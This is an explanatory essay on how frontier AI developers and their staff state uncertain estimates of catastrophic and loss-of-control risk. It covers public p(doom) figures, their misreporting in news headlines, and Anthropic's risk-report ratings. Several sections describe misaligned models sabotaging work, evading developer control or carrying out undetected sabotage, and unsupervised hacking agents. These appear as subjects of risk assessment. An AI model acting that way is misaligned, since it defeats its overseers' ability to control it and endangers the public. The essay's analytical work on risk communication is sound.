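# How Frontier AI Developers Should State Uncertain Catastrophic Risk Estimates to the Public

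## What a public risk estimate has to specify

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. California regulates them under Senate Bill 53 of 2025, which defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computational operations. A "large" frontier developer also has annual revenues above $500 million, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Leaders and staff of these companies tell the public that AI might cause a catastrophe, sometimes giving the likelihood as a percentage and sometimes as a word such as "low".

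Many of the warnings concern loss of control, a situation in which AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot regain control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses nearly the same definition, with the phrase "no clear path to regaining control". The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), sets a lower bar. It covers people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, even if they might later regain it. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, found no definition in common use and proposed three degrees instead. A "deviation" does some harm, but people contain it fairly easily. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard, though possible,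 to contain. "Strict" loss of control is as severe and permanent as an event can be, such as human extinction. A 10% chance of loss of control could therefore mean anything from an ordinary engineering problem to an emergency, depending on the degree.

### The parts of an estimate

A listener needs seven things to know what a risk figure asserts: the event, the time window, the conditions assumed, the likelihood, the confidence behind it, whose judgement it is, and which AI systems it covers. Here is an invented sentence that has them all:

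> Our safety team estimates a 10% chance that people will permanently lose control of AI systems by the end of 2036 if governments pass no new rules on training them. The estimate includes future systems and those of our competitors, and the team has low confidence in it.

Take out any one part and the sentence still reads well, but it no longer has one meaning.

| Part left out | What the listener can no longer tell |
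|---|---|
| Event | Whether "a 10% chance of an AI disaster" means a week of power cuts or the end of the species |
| Time window | Whether the danger belongs to this decade or to the whole century |
| Conditions | Whether the 10% already allows for laws that governments may yet pass |
| Likelihood | Whether "there is a chance" stands for 1% or 60% |
| Confidence | Whether the team has measured something or guessed |
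| Whose judgement | Whether this is the company's position or one employee's |
| Systems covered | Whether the danger comes from today's chatbot, from later models, or from the industry as a whole |

Published figures differ most obviously in the event they describe. People in the field often quote their p(doom), the probability that AI causes extinction or a similar disaster, but *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that the scenarios behind the word "doom" vary and that no standard method exists for calculating the probability. The wording of the event can change the figure substantially. In 2023, Paul Christiano, who once ran a safety team at OpenAI, published two estimates that could each be taken for his p(doom): 20% that most humans die within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI, and 46% that humanity has irreversibly messed up its future within the same period. Both are reprinted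 in *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

"Catastrophic risk", the chance of very large harm, covers an even wider range. The California law sets the minimum at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which a frontier model does one of several listed things, such as evading the control of its developer or user (Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* gives the full list). Extinction would kill about 160 million times as many people as the 50 in that threshold.

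*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three permanent outcomes: extinction, a collapse of civilisation from which people cannot recover, and a permanent loss of human influence over the future, which could happen even with everyone alive and prosperous. It also distinguishes these outcomes from a catastrophe that might lead to them. To use invented numbers, suppose a civilisation-scale AI catastrophe has a probability of 10%, and humanity avoids all three outcomes in nine out of ten such catastrophes. The probability of a catastrophe that leads to a permanent outcome is then 1%. The total probability of a permanent outcome also includes the chance that humanity gradually loses its influence for good without a catastrophe. A speaker who says "10%" could mean the probability of a catastrophe or of a permanent outcome, and in this example a catastrophe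 is ten times as likely as a permanent outcome caused by one.

Leaving out the time window causes a similar problem. If the danger is the same every year, a 10% chance over the ten years to the end of 2036 is about 1% a year, and continuing at that rate gives a total chance of roughly 54% by the end of 2100. A 10% chance over the whole period to the end of 2100 is about 0.14% a year.

Conditions are harder to see because speakers seldom notice their own assumptions. Suppose two people both say 10%. One thinks the chance is 10% whatever governments do. The other thinks it is 1% with strong rules and 11% without them, and gives strong rules a one-in-ten chance of passing (0.1 × 1% + 0.9 × 11% = 10%). Only the second person has a reason to campaign for the rules. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes this criticism of p(doom) in general: a single number doesn't show whether the speaker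 thinks the world can't prevent the disaster or thinks it can but won't. The book proposes giving several conditional estimates instead, each assuming a different response from society.

How precisely to state a condition is a matter of judgement. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, fixed a five-year horizon and asked how severe each risk would be "with pragmatic mitigations in place". The phrase was deliberately short, because a detailed policy scenario would have forced experts to accept assumptions they might reasonably reject. With no condition at all, some experts would have assumed the best safeguards and others the worst, and nobody could have interpreted the spread of answers. A company speaking to the public faces the same trade-off, and a short condition is much better than none.

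The likelihood itself can also be incomplete. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within a decade at "over 10%". This estimate has a lower bound but no upper bound, so it is consistent with both 11% and 90%.

### Likelihood and confidence

Likelihood is how probable an outcome is, and confidence is how well evidence and agreement support that judgement. Suppose two urns each hold 100 balls. Someone has checked that exactly 10 balls in the counted urn are red. Nobody has looked inside the sealed urn, so "10% red" is only a guess. A person who accepts the guess should bet the same way on a single draw from either urn, because the likelihood of drawing red is 10% for both, even though confidence is higher for the counted urn.

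Suppose you draw ten balls from each urn, putting each ball back before the next draw, and five of the ten are red both times. The estimate for the counted urn stays at 10%, since the result was a fluke. The estimate for the sealed urn should rise by an amount that depends on the weight given to the original guess. If that guess was worth about as much as ten earlier draws with one red among them, the new estimate is (1 + 5) / (10 + 10), or 30%. A developer that states low confidence is therefore warning the public that its estimate may change a lot when evidence arrives, and that a large revision will not mean someone made a mistake.

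Any probability given for loss of control of future AI systems is a judgement, because the underlying odds cannot be observed. Institutions with longer experience of such judgements report the probability separately from their confidence in it. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, has a scale for each. American intelligence agencies do much the same, and *Confidence Assertions in Cyber-Security for an Information-Sharing Environment* (2021) reproduces their language. High confidence generally means good information from several sources, and low confidence means doubtful, fragmentary or poorly corroborated information. The agencies add that a high-confidence judgement may still be wrong.

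A hurried reader can easily confuse "we have low confidence in our estimate of the risk" with "we are confident that the risk is low" because both use the word "low." The second statement is reassuring, but the first is nearly the opposite.

### Scoring a forecast, and the event that comes once

A person's past forecasts can give some reason to trust the next one. Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 10 of every 100 events they gave a 10% chance should happen, though luck will often make it 7 or 13. If 30 happened, the forecaster's "10%" means something nearer 30%.

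The Brier score for a forecast is (p − outcome)², where p is the stated probability and the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. A forecast of 10% scores (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 when the event does not happen and (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 when it does. Across many events that happen one time in ten, a forecaster who always says 10% averages 0.09, one who says 50% averages 0.25, and one who says 1% averages about 0.098. The true frequency gives the best average, so forecasters gain nothing by stating a probability other than the one they believe. But the penalty for saying 1% instead of 10% is small, and for rarer events such differences are close to zero.

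A forecast of human extinction can be tested only once, and nobody will be left to score it if extinction happens. If people survive past the deadline, the lower forecast always scores better, so a forecaster who said 1% beats one who said 10%. But survival is little evidence of which forecaster was right. Someone who initially thought each was equally likely to be right should afterwards give the one who said 10% about a 48% chance, down from 50%. A forecast of loss of control could be scored even if the event happened, provided it left people alive, but still only once.

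In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of the risk of extinction by AI rest only on personal judgement. Insurers can price car accidents because they have a reference class of similar past cases. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have counted thousands of small impacts and understand the physics that links small ones to large. Narayanan and Kapoor find neither past cases nor a theory for extinction by AI. They also argue that a forecaster's good record on other questions can't show that this judgement is reliable. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives an estimate below 1%. Identifying the worse forecaster with 95% confidence would take roughly a trillion forecasts under the Brier score, or about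 a hundred million under the logarithmic score, which penalises confident errors more heavily. Someone who routinely estimates one-in-a-million risks at 1% could therefore keep an excellent record for life.

A product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus replied, in *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, that stating probabilities makes people accountable because it builds a record of who predicts AI progress well. This is true for AI progress, where forecasts can be checked within months or years, but it doesn't solve the trillion-forecast problem. I think most forecasters would concede Narayanan and Kapoor's point that no track record can validate an estimate of extinction risk.

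The fact that these estimates can't be tested does not clearly mean that companies should stop giving figures, because a developer that calls the risk "low" instead is making the same untestable judgement more vaguely. Narayanan and Kapoor's better argument against numbers is that people tend to trust a quantified risk more than a described one, whatever its basis. That is a reason for developers to state their confidence in the figure beside it.

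Some of the steps that could lead to a catastrophe can be tested. Sienicki and Sienicki suggest estimating narrower probabilities: that people detect a specified dangerous behaviour in time, that they stop it once they have detected it, and that they recover from a specified disruption. Each estimate needs a defined set of tasks, an observation period and a criterion for success. These measurements constrain the final estimate but don't settle it, because results from today's systems may not carry over to more capable ones.

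### Whose judgement, and whose risk

A probability may be a first impression, formed from the arguments alone, or a view that also weighs what other informed people think. Speakers rarely say which they are giving, though the two can differ widely for the same person. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work behind modern AI, said in 2024 that he actually thought the existential threat was above 50%, but that a figure taking account of the opinions of everybody he knew would be 10 to 20%. The weighed view is usually the better guide for making a decision, but first impressions are more useful for pooling opinions because weighed views already include one another. If nine researchers adjust their estimates towards a tenth's, a journalist who averages all ten gives the tenth researcher's opinion too much weight.

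Absolute risk is the chance of the event from all sources combined. Added risk, which developers often call marginal risk, is how much one company or model changes that chance relative to a baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that developers choose different baselines, and that absolute risk can climb unnoticed while each step looks small. Suppose that each of twenty successive releases adds half a percentage point to the risk from the models already on the market. Developers can truthfully describe the added risk of each release as very small, even though the total rises by ten percentage points.

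Competition widens the gap. If two companies each sell a model that could cause the same disaster on its own, either can claim that withdrawing its model would barely reduce the risk, and both may be right even though the danger remains. A chief executive can therefore speak of a 10% risk from AI while a company document rates the risk from its newest model as very low, and both statements may be sincere and consistent. The first covers the whole industry, including models that do not yet exist, and the second covers one product now on sale. People who are told neither the scope nor the baseline may mistake the lower estimate for the total risk from AI.

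## What AI company leaders and researchers have said in public

Company leaders mostly give their estimates of AI catastrophe in interviews, podcasts and social media posts, without having to define their terms. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave one of the most quoted estimates at a summit in September 2025. When the interviewer asked for his p(doom), Amodei said he hated the term, then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well", according to Axios' *Amodei on AI*. Axios defined p(doom) as the probability that AI destroys humanity, but Amodei's answer could also cover a dictatorship or mass unemployment. His two figures add up to 100%, so taken literally they leave no chance of a mixed future, which he is very unlikely to have meant.

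When AI company leaders have not said which event their estimates refer to, journalists have supplied one, and not always the same one. In June 2025 Axios' *Behind the Curtain* gave Amodei's p(doom) as 10% to 25% and presented odds of that size as the chance that AI "wipes away our species". In September 2026 Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* called the same range the chance of "a catastrophic outcome", which most people might survive. TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* praised Amodei for quantifying the uncertainty, though he only said how likely he thinks a bad outcome is and gave no indication of how good his evidence is.

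Reports of Elon Musk's estimate also differ. Axios reported in 2025 that Musk, whose company makes the Grok models, put the risk "as high as 20%", which is an upper limit. In 2026 it reported that he put the risk "around 20%", which is a central estimate. The journalist Amanda Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, lists Musk at 10% to 30%. Musk has also said that AI will "most likely" be good, which is consistent with any risk below 50%.

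Other leaders avoid numbers. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said on a podcast in 2025 that "the underlying risk is actually pretty high", but called himself an optimist because humanity is more likely to rally against the risk as it gets higher. Pichai therefore has two probabilities in mind, one before people respond and one after, and he didn't give a figure for either.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told an Oxford audience in May 2026 that in some plausible scenarios AI had "a non-zero chance of killing everyone on the planet", as NDTV's *Anthropic Co-Founder Warns There Is 'Non-Zero Chance' AI Could Kill Everyone* reported. "Non-zero" doesn't indicate how large the chance is, since even one in a billion would qualify. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Axios that "we are just sailing in unknown waters", which conveys low confidence but gives no likelihood. Yann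 LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, has called doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", a comparison that helps only listeners who already have a probability for nuclear war.

Geoffrey Hinton estimates the likelihood at 10% to 20%, and he is unusual in having said how weak the basis for his estimate is. He told CNN that anybody who gives such probabilities "is really just making a wild guess". The remark is better understood as a statement of very low confidence in his estimate than as a retraction of it. Other speakers leave out such statements of confidence, and reporters can easily omit Hinton's. Axios printed the range with the remark in one article of September 2026 and without it in another.

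| Speaker | Date | Claim | Missing from the claim as reported | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | 2024 | 10% to 20% chance that AI causes human extinction | Time window, conditions | Axios |
| Elon Musk | By June 2025 | Risk "as high as 20%" that AI destroys the world | Time window, conditions, confidence, lower limit | Axios |
| Sundar Pichai, Google | 2025 | Underlying risk "actually pretty high" | Event, time window, numerical likelihood, confidence | Axios |
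| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | September 2025 | 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" | Defined event, time window, conditions, confidence | Axios |
| Jack Clark, Anthropic | May 2026 | "Non-zero chance" of killing everyone | Time window, any useful likelihood, confidence | NDTV |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | By September 2026 | "Sailing in unknown waters" | Event, time window, likelihood | Axios |
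| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | September 2026 | More than 10% chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade | Conditions, confidence, upper limit | Axios |

### The resignation of Jacob Coxon

Few people outside the industry paid attention to such figures until 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. He wrote that AI's builders "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade". He added that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but admit their fear in private.

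Coxon accused OpenAI and Anthropic of racing towards self-improving superintelligence, meaning AI that is far more capable than people and can build better versions of itself. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) reported that he thought OpenAI's staff had not taken in what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff had but pressed on because they thought no rival would act as responsibly. He also suggested that the world might need a temporary ban on improving AI models. His post had more than 150 million views within two days.

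Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), replied the same day that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He said Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. Fox LA's *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* gives the fullest account of his posts.

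Hubinger then added a clarification that got much less attention. Citing Anthropic's latest risk report, he wrote that he thought "the risk from present models is low". He was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. The low rating and the 10% are compatible because they cover different systems.

Taken together, Hubinger's posts are more complete than any chief executive's statement in the table. He defined the event and the time window, and made clear which systems he fears. A careful reader can also tell that the 10% is his own judgement, because he wrote "I personally think" of that figure. He claimed to speak for a group in "We really do earnestly believe", but only about what AI *could* do. He left out an upper limit, his confidence and any conditions. The missing conditions matter a good deal because he said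 that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence, but not whether his 10% assumes that nobody finds one.

Samuel Marks, who leads an oversight research team at Anthropic, also posted in a personal capacity. He wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)" and that this could happen in the next few years. He gave no likelihood, and including "similarly bad outcomes" makes the event broader than Hubinger's. He also said that more senior employees are generally more worried, which companies could check with an anonymous staff survey.

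### Support, dismissal and what leaders said next

Hinton told the BBC that a 10% risk of extinction "seems a not unreasonable estimate". Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said he now saw "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Both remarks appear in Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026).

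Christiano's statement shows how hard it is to follow a change of mind when the form of the estimate changes. In May 2023, *OpenAI's former top safety researcher says there's a '10 to 20% chance'* (Bove, 2023) reported his estimate of a 10 to 20% chance that AI would take over and leave many or most people dead. He sounded more alarmed in 2026, but the "meaningful risk" he described then could be higher or lower than 10 to 20%, and it covered a different event and time window. He also made a much stronger conditional claim. If people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he wrote, "I expect we will permanently lose control of it", and then "most people could die". "Expect" suggests a probability above 50% if the condition holds, but his overall estimate also depends on how likely he thinks the condition is, which he didn't say. Christiano joined OpenAI's board and its safety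 committee the same week.

Two days before Coxon resigned, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a warning in which, according to Nolan, he called the race towards recursive self-improvement risky and favoured both voluntary slowdowns and binding rules. In July more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies had signed a letter asking for tools to slow automated AI development. The letter is good evidence that worry about the pace of AI goes well beyond a few people at Anthropic, but weaker evidence for Coxon's claim about what "the people building AI" believe, because someone can want AI development slowed without thinking that extinction is likely.

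Critics quickly dismissed the warning. A senior Pentagon official called it a "doom loop", according to *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026). Others suspected a sales pitch or an attempt to shape regulation. That suspicion doesn't fit Coxon well, since he left two months before his Anthropic equity would have vested.

Some journalists thought the warning too vague to act on. Taylor Lorenz accused Coxon of "vagueposting", and Ian Krietzberg of Puck News pointed out that Coxon had revealed no non-public information about either company. *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026) quotes both. Forlini largely agrees with them, and wanted Coxon to name dangerous projects that companies could cancel, or occasions when executives ignored warning signs. Even a carefully stated probability would not have met this complaint,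 because people need evidence about a company's conduct to judge it.

Politicians used the warning anyway. Senator Bernie Sanders, who had proposed a ban on superintelligence, arranged a briefing for senators on AI's "extraordinary dangers". In Britain, within about a day of the warning, Darren Jones, a former chief secretary to Keir Starmer, cited Hubinger's personal estimate in a letter to Andy Burnham calling for a multinational treaty on AI, the radio station Gaydio reported.

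Amodei responded over the following weekend. On 12 September he published an essay calling for slower improvement of AI models, and the CNN presenter Anderson Cooper asked him whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. Amodei said he agreed with Coxon "more than he disagreed", according to The Stochastic Parrot's *We Asked Nine AI Models If They Want to Kill Everyone* (2026). This is an editorial on a machine-run news site, so it is a weak source for the wording. Coxon had said that AI could kill everyone, that Anthropic was acting irresponsibly and that a temporary ban might be necessary. If the report is accurate, Amodei could still reject any one of these claims.

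The next day CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* led with his accusation that "for too long the industry lied" about the risks. A companion CBS story, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI*, led with his view that this growth was a "warning sign that we need to slow down", and neither headline included a probability.

In late November, Amodei said rival executives repeat slogans such as "human control and agency" without doing anything different in their products, which he called "vibes-based commercial and political positioning". *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) also reports his view that it may make sense to slow or stop some uses of AI, partly to limit its ability to develop more powerful systems by itself. His complaint about slogans is fair, but none of the remarks in the article includes a likelihood, so readers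 can't tell whether his 25% estimate has gone up or down since 2025.

### How headlines changed the claims

Coxon's deadline was the end of the decade, while Hubinger's "next decade" ran to about September 2036. Some reporters kept the two apart, but others did not. Forlini's headline attributed "by 2030" to Coxon, a reasonable reading of his words. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* gave Hubinger's figure with "in the next 10 years", attributed it to an Anthropic safety researcher, and mentioned Coxon separately as a "departing employee".

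The headline of Chen (2026), *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, combines Hubinger's probability with Coxon's deadline and attributes the result to Coxon, although the article itself correctly credits the figure to Hubinger. Neither man's post makes that claim. If the risk were the same every year, a 10% chance over ten years would mean about a 4.4% chance by the end of 2030, so the headline more than doubles the risk for that period. Hubinger may well expect the risk to vary from year to year, depending on when superintelligence arrives, but his posts give no figure for 2030.

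*Anthropic Safety Researcher Quits, Warns AI Could Kill All Humans By 2036* (Leong, 2026) makes the opposite mistake. It attributes Hubinger's deadline to Coxon and describes him as having a job like Hubinger's, but Coxon had trained models to be more capable and had not worked on safety. Readers who believe that a safety researcher quit over extinction risk will probably assume that he had studied that risk professionally.

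Some news coverage also misreported employment status. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* opened with "three Anthropic researchers" warning that AI could destroy humans "this decade", but one of the three, Coxon, had just left the company, and Hubinger had named a period that runs well past 2030. CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"* correctly identified Coxon as a former employee. The distinction affects how people judge a warning, because a former employee is freer to speak and has less to gain from the company's success, while a current safety lead can see the latest models but may share in the profits.

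The CBS News headline *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* omits that the estimate covers the next decade. A 10% chance at any time in the future is a much weaker claim than a 10% chance by 2036. Shendruk, who criticizes the number, quotes Hubinger's "within the next decade" accurately, but a few lines later mistakenly refers to the chance that AI will destroy us "by 2030".

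In PBS News Hour's *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026), the attribution of Hubinger's estimate changed twice within minutes. Hubinger had written "I personally", but the guest, Amrith Ramkumar of *The Wall Street Journal*, paraphrased this as "we think there's a more than 10 percent chance". The presenter, Geoff Bennett, then attributed "a roughly 10 percent chance" to Coxon, which also turned Hubinger's lower limit into a central estimate. A viewer could reasonably have concluded that Anthropic as a company puts the risk of extinction at about 10%.

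The original wording was partly at fault. "The next decade" can mean the next ten years or the 2030s, and "the end of the decade" sounds much like it. The qualification about existing models was in a separate post, so a journalist could quote the alarming sentence without seeing it. A single post with "before September 2036" and "from future systems" in the same sentence as the number would have been harder to misreport.

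### Whether a personal number passes for measurement

In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (2026), Jake Gold, a software engineer who builds AI infrastructure, argues that most non-technical people who hear "10%" from Anthropic's alignment science lead will take it for an expert estimate, and that nobody can be an expert on an event no one has ever observed. He draws much the same contrast as Narayanan and Kapoor, but with epidemiologists during COVID instead of insurers and astronomers. Gold accepts that technical people use personal probabilities to compare and update their beliefs, but says the public can't tell such a probability from one based on data. He wants insiders to explain publicly how things could go wrong and leave out the figure.

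Shendruk makes the same point more bluntly, calling p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". She thinks a well-known expert's reputation takes the place of the data that should support an estimate, so the public has to trust the person instead of the method. The software engineer Bryan Cantrill, whose response Gold recommends, thought it irresponsible for technologists to spread fear this way.

They are right about how the number sounds. Axios observed that people inside a lab may use a 10% p(doom) as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a new technology, while people outside hear a safety warning, as they would if Boeing's head of safety gave the next generation of aircraft a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe. The PBS broadcast is a small example. Hubinger described his figure as a personal estimate, but that qualification had been dropped by the following day.

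Gold's remarks about Hubinger's career are less persuasive. He notes that Hubinger graduated in 2019 and has less than ten years of professional experience. But Gold also says that nobody has a track record of predicting AI extinction, which would include older researchers. Hinton, who has worked on neural networks for decades, arrived at a similar figure and called it a guess.

The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, attacked the posts on different grounds. He argues that if Hubinger and Marks mean what they wrote, staff of an American company are saying that they are building a weapon of mass destruction, may not be able to keep it from going off, and won't stop. He thinks the real danger comes not from AI in general but from agents, programs that repeatedly prompt a language model for the next action and then carry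 it out. The dangerous ones have hacking tools, a model without its usual safeguards, and few limits on their actions, and they run unsupervised for days. He says companies could stop making these agents more powerful and lose almost no revenue.

Newport's interpretation is more useful to a regulator than a bare percentage because it specifies a kind of system and a way to respond to it, but it's probably not what Hubinger meant. Newport supposes that Hubinger was referring to agents like those behind the hacking incidents of summer 2026. Hubinger said in his clarification that the risk from present models was low and that he feared superintelligence. Eliminating today's riskiest agents would leave most of that worry in place unless it also slowed work on self-improving AI.

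The main reply to these critics is that if insiders stayed silent, the public would miss something it ought to know. Axios' editors conceded that the warnings were "impossible to validate or appraise" but published them anyway, arguing that members of Congress and federal agencies need to know what the creators of AI think is possible. Forlini complained about vagueness but also wanted more insiders to speak. If Coxon is right that executives sound calmer in the press than in private, discouraging frank statements would leave the public with only the calmer version.

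Gold could accept most of this, since he doesn't object to warnings. The remaining dispute is whether a warning is better without a number, and the September episode gives some reason to doubt that it is. Coxon's most quoted sentence was a warning with no probability, as Gold recommends. "Could kill us all" is true whether the chance is one in a million or one in two, and within two days a headline writer had supplied somebody else's 10%. Hubinger, by giving a figure, at least told people roughly how worried he was. Lawmakers can also take into account that the person leading Anthropic's alignment research puts the chance of extinction within ten years above one in ten, even if that estimate turns out to be far off.

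## How developers rate catastrophic risk in their formal reports

When Hubinger wrote that the risk from present models was low, he cited a risk report, a developer's formal published assessment of the catastrophic risk from its models. Anthropic has published several since October 2025, and the one he cited is 186 pages long. Each ends with a rating of a few words, such as "very low", and no percentage. The reports provide a great deal of evidence, whereas the numbers the public has heard in interviews came with little.

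### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic began with a practice report on Claude Opus 4, its most capable model when the writing started. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) considered the risk that a misaligned model would do something on its own that contributes to a later catastrophe, and rated it "very low, but not fully negligible". They also said they were "moderately confident" in two of the claims supporting this rating: that Opus 4 had no consistent dangerous goals and that it could not reliably carry out complex sabotage undetected.

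Anthropic changed its wording slightly in its *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 and again in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview. It then dropped the word "very" in its August *Risk Report* (2026).

| Published | Models mainly assessed | Rating for misalignment or sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | "Very low, but not fully negligible" |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | "Very low but not negligible" |
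| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | "Very low, but higher than for previous models" |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and "Model 2", which Anthropic uses only internally | "Low" |

The April rating shows that the risk can rise without leaving its category. Mythos Preview was a bigger jump in ability than earlier releases, so Anthropic gave less weight to its good experience with older models. Anthropic had also found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security. The phrase "higher than for previous models" gave the direction of the change but not its size. It would fit a rise from 0.01% to 0.02% or from 0.1% to 0.9%.

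Anthropic itself has not always kept "low" and "very low" distinct. Its February *Risk Report* (2026) rates four threats in a table. Sabotage and the production of known chemical or biological weapons are both "very low but not negligible". Automated research and development (R&D), in which AI speeds up technical progress, including progress in AI, is "very low". New kinds of chemical or biological weapon are "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". Directly below the table, Anthropic summed up all four as "low". On the table's scale, that is a worse rating than three of them received, though Anthropic presumably meant the word in its everyday sense.

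The same two ratings were mixed up again in June, when the system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 (the technical document that accompanies a new model) gave the alignment risk as "low" in its summary and "very low" in the body. Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary on 25 June. Seven weeks later, Axios reported on the difference between the two ratings in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*.

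Anthropic has also changed a rating after the fact. In February it rated a risk "very low" and listed filters against bioweapons among the protections behind that rating. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that such filters had been off for eleven months while contractors exchanged 133 million messages with Anthropic's models. In August Anthropic reclassified the February risk as "low". The model had not changed, but Anthropic had learned more about its safeguards, and such a rating depends as much on safeguards as on the model.

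### What the ratings cover

Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" to mean the most severe harms from advanced AI, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". The company deliberately does not use a legal definition here. An accident that killed 60 people could count as a catastrophe under California's law yet be far less severe than anything these ratings describe.

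The sabotage rating also concerns actions that would make a later catastrophe much more likely, rather than the catastrophe itself. Anthropic's example is a proportional increase of 50% or more. Suppose the chance of a global catastrophe is 10%, and sabotage by a present model would raise it to 15%. If the chance of such sabotage is 1%, the possibility of sabotage adds 0.05 percentage points to the total. The rating excludes the original 10%, so a reader who takes "very low" as Anthropic's estimate of the chance that AI destroys the world has badly misread it.

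Anthropic assesses both marginal risk and absolute risk, which it unusually defines as the risk the whole industry would pose if every developer had models and practices similar to Anthropic's. If Anthropic's safeguards are better than its rivals', this assessment describes a safer industry than the one that exists. The February summary table gives a single overall rating for each threat and doesn't indicate whether that rating is for marginal or absolute risk.

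Anthropic narrowed its definition of sabotage between reports. In February, sabotage could include a model's "more innocent mistakes" in high-stakes situations, but the April and August reports excluded honest mistakes. The April rating of "higher than for previous models" therefore compares a narrower threat with a broader one, so the increase is somewhat larger than it looks.

None of the summary ratings has a numerical range attached. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a long commentary on the August document, thought that no strict definition separated "very low", "low" and "medium", which left the conclusion "kind of vibey". Anthropic does use probabilities elsewhere in the August report, in its discussion of new biological weapons. Mowshowitz gives the steps:

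- Each threat actor has a 1% to 10% chance of attempting to develop such a weapon.
- Each attempt has a 1% to 10% chance of success.
- A successful developer has a 5% to 20% chance per decade of using the weapon or letting it escape.

Multiplying the lowest figures gives 1 in 200,000 for each actor, and multiplying the highest gives 1 in 500. With ten such actors, the range would be roughly 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, the same range that Mowshowitz reports from Anthropic. The upper end is 400 times the lower.

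This calculation is much easier to criticise than a word, and Mowshowitz promptly criticised it. He thought the estimated chance of use was far too low, given how often dangerous materials have escaped by accident. He also pointed out that the chance of success should depend on how much AI helps. Anthropic rated the biological risk from its present models "low, but not negligible" without tying that phrase to any part of the range. The calculation shows that the company can publish rough numbers for a deeply uncertain threat, though it did not do so for misalignment.

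### How the August rating was put together

In April, Anthropic reasoned that for a model to cause harm, it must attempt something harmful and the attempt must succeed. In its August method, Anthropic takes each kind of misalignment and multiplies the probability that it occurs, the harm expected if it does, and the share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. As a hypothetical example, a 1% chance of a misaligned model, an expected toll of a million deaths without safeguards, and safeguards that prevent 90% of the harm would give an expected 1,000 deaths.

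This calculation gives an amount of harm, so a "low" result is not strictly a likelihood. A government would prepare very differently for a 10% chance of 100,000 deaths than for a 0.001% chance of a billion deaths, though both come to 10,000 expected deaths.

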